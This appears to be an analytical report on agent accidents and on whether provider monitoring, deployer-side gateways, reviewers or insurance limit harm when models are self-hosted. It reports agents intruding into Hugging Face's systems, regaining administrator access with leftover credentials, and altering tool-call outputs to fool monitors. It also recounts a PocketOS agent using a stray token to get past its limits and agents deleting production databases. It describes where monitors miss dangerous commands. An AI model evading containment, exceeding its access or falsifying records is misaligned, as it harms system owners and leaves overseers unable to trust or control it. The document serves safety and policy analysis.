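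Training seems to matter as well as raw ability. OpenAI's unreleased research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. It carried out the main chain of the Hugging Face attack. A GPT-5.6 agent repeated one of the break-ins, but Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to get broader access. This evidence is only suggestive because it doesn't come from a controlled comparison of the two models.

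Sharing also makes access last longer. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had revoked old credentials in an earlier clean-up, but these agents could make new ones. A deployer who wants to limit a group of agents has to consider everything that earlier sessions have left within their reach.

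An equally capable model on private hardware could have found the same flaws. Companies that host their own models will probably face agents with these abilities somewhat later, because open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, and they will often have smaller security teams than OpenAI's.

OpenAI has responded mainly by tightening the limits on its agents. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, and it is adding controls to stop a compromised system from changing its network rules. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the researchers are right, permissions still determine the worst case, but nobody can be sure in advance what a very capable agent's permissions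 are.

### What the provider's presence was worth

The incidents are strong evidence that hosting a model does not ensure that the provider will stop an accident in time. OpenAI did not prevent the intrusion, even though it had the agents' full records, a security team on call and an alert two weeks earlier.

These incidents are weaker evidence against the monitoring that customers now get, because the developers had switched much of it off. Later tests suggest that live monitoring could have stopped many of the sessions, especially the long ones, but the developers ran those tests themselves, on incidents they already knew about. A fairer test would hide a few harmful sessions among thousands of ordinary ones and measure how quickly the monitor ended them.

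The conditions were also unusual. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures, Bouke calculates how much likelier an unsolved task was to come up there than a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

OpenAI had also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing that about 7% of agents at the highest reasoning setting used the message board, and almost none at the three lowest. An agent that sorts invoices on a modest budget has less reason and less time to find a way out.

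Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened during a customer's ordinary use. It matches the Replit case, in which the agent did the damage with access it already had.

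## Whether the second layer has to come from the provider

In several of the 2026 incidents, the company hosting the model learned of the damage late, and outsiders such as Hugging Face's security team did much of the work of limiting it. An agent may therefore need a second check on top of its permissions, but the provider may not have to run it.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the deployer should have the final say over each important action, because it knows its own contracts, approval rules and legal duties, and bears the loss if the action goes wrong. A provider with the final say would have "authority without consequence". Providers would still test their models and hold back dangerous ones, because they know most about what the models can do. Of the five sets of public rules and guidance Wang compares, those from Singapore and the US standards agency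 NIST lean strongly towards the deployer, while the European Union's lean towards the provider but still give deployers duties. Wang's argument is about who should decide, and it leaves open whether a deployer's own check would catch as many accidents as a provider's.

### Building the check on the deployer's side

A company that runs an open-weight model in its own server room can place a gateway, a program that screens tool calls, between the agent and the systems it works on. The gateway holds the real credentials, so the agent has to send its requests through it. If the agent tries to delete the folder of old exports, the gateway checks for a backup and, if there is none, holds the request until a person approves it. But the agent could bypass the gateway if it found other credentials. The PocketOS agent found a working token in an unrelated file, so the company would also need network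 rules that block direct connections to services like Railway.

A separate model can compare each proposed command with what the user asked for. To limit financial losses, the company can set a spending cap at its bank or cloud host, where the agent can't raise it. It can also give a different team the power to shut down the agent's container and cancel the gateway's credentials. Shutting down the container would stop a deletion script already running inside it, which a provider can't do by withholding the model's next reply.

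The monitor needs records that the agent can't change. Hua and colleagues point out that investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion found agents altering what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A gateway on another machine can keep its own log.

OpenAI hosts its own models and still puts deployer-side limits on its staff's coding agents. It requires Codex to run in a sandbox, lets the agent connect to expected destinations, and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar one.

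A check like this needn't take much of people's time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and a reviewing model examined the other 720. It refused seven, and the agents then found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A small company with a similar sandbox might have to answer only a few questions per 10,000 actions, but it would also have to maintain the reviewer and respond to its alerts.

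### Checks that come with hosted agents

The reviewer in that example, Codex's Auto-review, is part of the harness. It reads each request with a shortened transcript of the session, and Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer's policy is in Codex's open-source code, and companies can adapt it. The procedure would work the same way if the agent's main model ran on private hardware.

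But the reviewer is an OpenAI model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch). Aident's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found?*, a software vendor's guide, warns that the reviewer may be unavailable when a customer connects Codex to another provider, and recommends manual approval in the meantime. A deployer that hosts its own model would have to supply a replacement. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by taking an irreversible step. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and users' intentions, so a weaker open-weight reviewer would probably miss more.

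In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness can either send its own requests to the reviewing model or ask the server to review the action as part of the ordinary model request. Auto mode supports only Claude models, so a deployer that hosts its own model would have to copy the design. Another part of auto mode scans tool outputs for planted instructions and runs on Anthropic's servers.

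| Check | Where it runs | What a self-hosting deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and rules that forbid particular commands | Deployer's computer | A harness that supports them |
| Codex Auto-review | Harness, with a separate reviewing model | A replacement reviewer |
| Claude Code's review of actions | Harness or server | A copy of the design and a reviewer |
| Claude Code's scan for planted instructions | Anthropic's servers | A substitute scanner |
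| OpenAI's Astra monitor | OpenAI's servers | A substitute monitor and people to respond |

There is good evidence that such reviewers catch dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

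Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database. This is one of the few published comparisons that accounts for severity. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

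The company also describes a near miss in which an agent on its internal systems tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A deployer could have put a similar reviewer in front of a self-hosted model.

### Who can switch the check off

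A deployer who misjudges the danger may give the agent too much access and also turn off the check that would have caught its mistake. The two safeguards then fail for the same reason, so they are not independent.

This can happen with hosted models too. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In Codex, Auto-review has nothing to review if the user sets approvals to "never". The user controls these checks, so hosting the model doesn't make them independent of the deployer.

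A company can reduce the problem by letting someone other than the agent's user control the settings. Rules that forbid particular commands in Claude Code still apply in bypass mode, and a company's central Codex policy overrides the user's. A self-hosting company can do the same with its gateway, ideally by putting it under a security team that doesn't report to the people who want the agent's work finished. A provider's server-side monitor has an advantage here, because even the head of the customer's company can't switch it off in a hurry.

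But a provider's check may share blind spots with the provider's model. By default, Claude Code sends its review requests to another Claude model, and Auto-review also uses a model from the agent's own developer. Using a reviewer from another company may not help much, since Yang found no clear advantage in combining judges from different companies.

Even people and models can miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%). They refused 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Some of the commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. A gateway that checks for a backup or enforces a spending cap doesn't have to recognise them, so it complements a reviewing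 model better than a second reviewer of the same text would.

### What one deployer cannot easily copy

A provider can compare accidents across many customers, which no single company can do, but companies could do this together by sharing reports. If 200 companies that each run 100 sessions a week shared reports, they would see a mistake that happens once in 20,000 sessions about once a week. They would first have to notice their accidents and be willing to tell each other about them.

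Outside staff are easier to replace. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that a fully local agent leaves almost no traces that outsiders can see. The operating system keeps some, but reading them requires privileged access to the machine. The deployer has that access and can give it to an outside security company.

If the work is confidential, the outside company could inspect the monitoring system without reading every session. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses chains of agents in which one agent hands work to a second, which hands part of it to a third. The first may be unable to watch the third, so it relies on the second, whose monitoring a trusted outside party has certified. A self-hosting deployer could obtain a similar certificate for its own monitor. It would have to renew the certificate after major changes, because a monitor that worked last year might not catch a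 new model's mistakes.

A deployer also cannot correct every copy of a model. A careful company can replace its own copy, so this limitation matters much more when estimating the combined harm from all copies.

### Commercial hosts of open-weight models

Commercial hosts of open-weight models promise little outside checking in their published terms. By default, Fireworks keeps no prompts or replies for open models. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Together AI's customers turn off storage, after which the company keeps their data only while it processes each request. Thinking Machines, whose service includes open models, has the right to monitor customers' use under its *Service Terms of Use*, but no obligation to do so. AWS reserves the right to use automated detection on Bedrock for the stated purpose of finding violations of terms and policies,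 but an honest customer whose agent deletes the wrong folder has probably violated none.

A host can check traffic without storing it, so a host that keeps data only briefly may still monitor these models. But none of these clauses requires the host to stop an agent that is causing an accident.

Developers of closed models reserve more power. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company keep and review traffic for models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it has promised the customer zero data retention. OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero retention. It also offers an arrangement in which it runs automated safety monitoring while the customer controls storage.

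A model's developer can also oversee its use through another company's service. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to Claude, tells its customers that Anthropic may run risk classifiers on their prompts and outputs. A deployer who leaves OpenAI's API loses the Astra monitor, but one who moves an open-weight model from Fireworks to private hardware may lose no oversight of accidents.

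### Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2

Relying on a provider can also slow the response to an accident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first detected the July intrusion with its own system, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then tried to use commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

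Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data, including the credentials in it, never left Hugging Face's systems.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, presents this as a clear example of how open models increase safety by making cyber defence easier. Hugging Face draws the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

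Hugging Face's reading fits the evidence better. GLM 5.2 helped the company understand an intrusion that had already happened. The episode doesn't show that an open-weight model would have prevented the intrusion, or that agents cause less damage when their deployers host the model. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed its work, so we don't know how much they added to the harm.

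Most deployers would run into this problem less often. A log of the PocketOS deletion contains a normal request to a storage company, which a cyberattack filter is unlikely to block. But if a deployer's agent had broken into another company's servers, the provider's filter might block the deployer's requests for help finding out which servers. A company can avoid this by using a hosted model for daily work and keeping a tested open-weight model for emergencies.

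Provider checks can also interrupt normal work when they fail. In Claude Code's auto mode, if the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, the harness blocks the action, even if it is harmless.

### Judging an open-weight release

People who oppose the release of a model's weights sometimes point to accidents like those at Replit and PocketOS. To see how much a release adds to the severity of accidents, one should compare the same accident in two deployments with the same model and permissions, one with provider oversight and one without:

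$$\Delta=L_{\text{no oversight}}-L_{\text{oversight}}.$$

The whole loss counts against the release only if the deployer would otherwise have used no agent. If the deployer would otherwise have used another open-weight model without oversight, the release removes no oversight and $\Delta$ is zero. The released model may still have accidents more or less often than the other model, but that difference in frequency needs a separate estimate.

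This example uses invented figures for three deployers. A careful firm has limited its agent to data worth 5,000 dollars. An accident destroys 100 dollars' worth a minute, and the provider would stop it after five minutes, the firm's own security team after ten. A hobbyist has given an agent full access to a home computer with files and accounts worth 20,000 dollars. A slow accident there costs 200 dollars a minute and lasts an hour if nobody stops it. The provider would again stop it after five minutes. The third deployer gives an agent the same access as the hobbyist but would not have used one without the release, perhaps because their records must stay in the building. The example assumes that when an accident happens within a single call, the provider reacts only afterwards.

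| Deployer | Slow accident without the release | Slow accident with it | Added loss | Added loss from a one-call accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | $500 | $1,000 | $500 | $0 |
| Hobbyist | $1,000 | $12,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| Would otherwise use no agent | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |

The careful firm loses little protection by self-hosting because it has its own second check. The hobbyist has nobody else to stop the agent, so self-hosting is a serious loss if they would otherwise have used a provider that monitors for accidents. If they would otherwise have used an open-weight model from a host that doesn't check commands, they lose no protection by self-hosting.

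The hobbyist can also reduce the difference without a monitor. Suppose they limit the loss from an accident to 1,000 dollars by running the agent under a separate account with no access to their bank and keeping copies of their files on an unplugged drive. A slow accident then reaches that limit in five minutes, which is when the provider would have stepped in, so self-hosting adds nothing to the loss.

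For the third deployer, the release makes agent accidents possible in the first place. It also brings the benefits of the agent's work, and a fair estimate of the harm would subtract the accidents the deployer would have had doing the same job by hand. If a release mainly attracts such deployers, most of its added harm comes from more agents running with broad access, and the lack of a provider explains only part of it.

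These comparisons leave out deliberate misuse, where the added harm could be much larger.

A developer could estimate some of these figures before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer offers partial access first, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts its safeguards before a full release. During partial access, the developer could record how often its monitor stops accidents and estimate the damage they would have done. Özcan and colleagues similarly want developers to base a model's openness on demonstrated safety. For accidents, the results would be most useful if the testers included people who run agents at home, since results from careful companies alone would underestimate hobbyists' losses.

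### Insurance for verified limits

Insurance could give deployers a reason to limit their agents wherever the model runs. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, and companies are unsure whether an autonomous agent fits the usual definition of an attacker, according to *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small firms' agents, covering situations that standard cyber and general liability policies do not (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The insurance broker Lockton expects that agents making transactions on their own could change how insurers assess and price the risk (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

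Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that destroys everything its agent can reach. If the agent can reach $100,000 worth of assets, an insurer needs to charge at least $1,000 a year to cover the expected claims. If narrower permissions limit the loss to $5,000, the insurer needs only $50. The insurer could test that limit before setting the price. It could also give a discount for monitoring that passed a drill, whether a provider or the company's own team did the monitoring.

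The insurer also has to know that the limits stayed in place after the test. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes Omega, a system that runs agents under detailed rules about their actions and keeps records that reveal tampering. An insurer could require similar records from any deployer.

Hua and colleagues have built a system that pays users a fixed sum when an agent breaks a specific rule, such as a cap on payments or a ban on unauthorised deletions. The company operating the agent deposits money in advance, and the harness records the agent's tool calls. If a user reports a violation, an independent verifier checks the record against the rule to decide whether the claim is valid. The system works with two open-source harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, and doesn't depend on who hosts the model.

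On three sets of test tasks, it detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the researchers changed the harnesses to record users' permissions and other relevant information in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8%. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both cases. A self-hosting deployer is often both the operator and the user, so its own deposit would not protect it from a loss. It would need an outside insurer, which could use the same rules and records.

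A rule-based insurance policy would still miss some ordinary accidents. If a user authorises the deletion of old exports and the folder holds the only copy of the customer records, cover for unauthorised deletions would not apply. The insurer would have to cover the actual loss or require a backup as a condition of the policy. Either way, it would have to record what the loss cost and whether anyone could restore the data.
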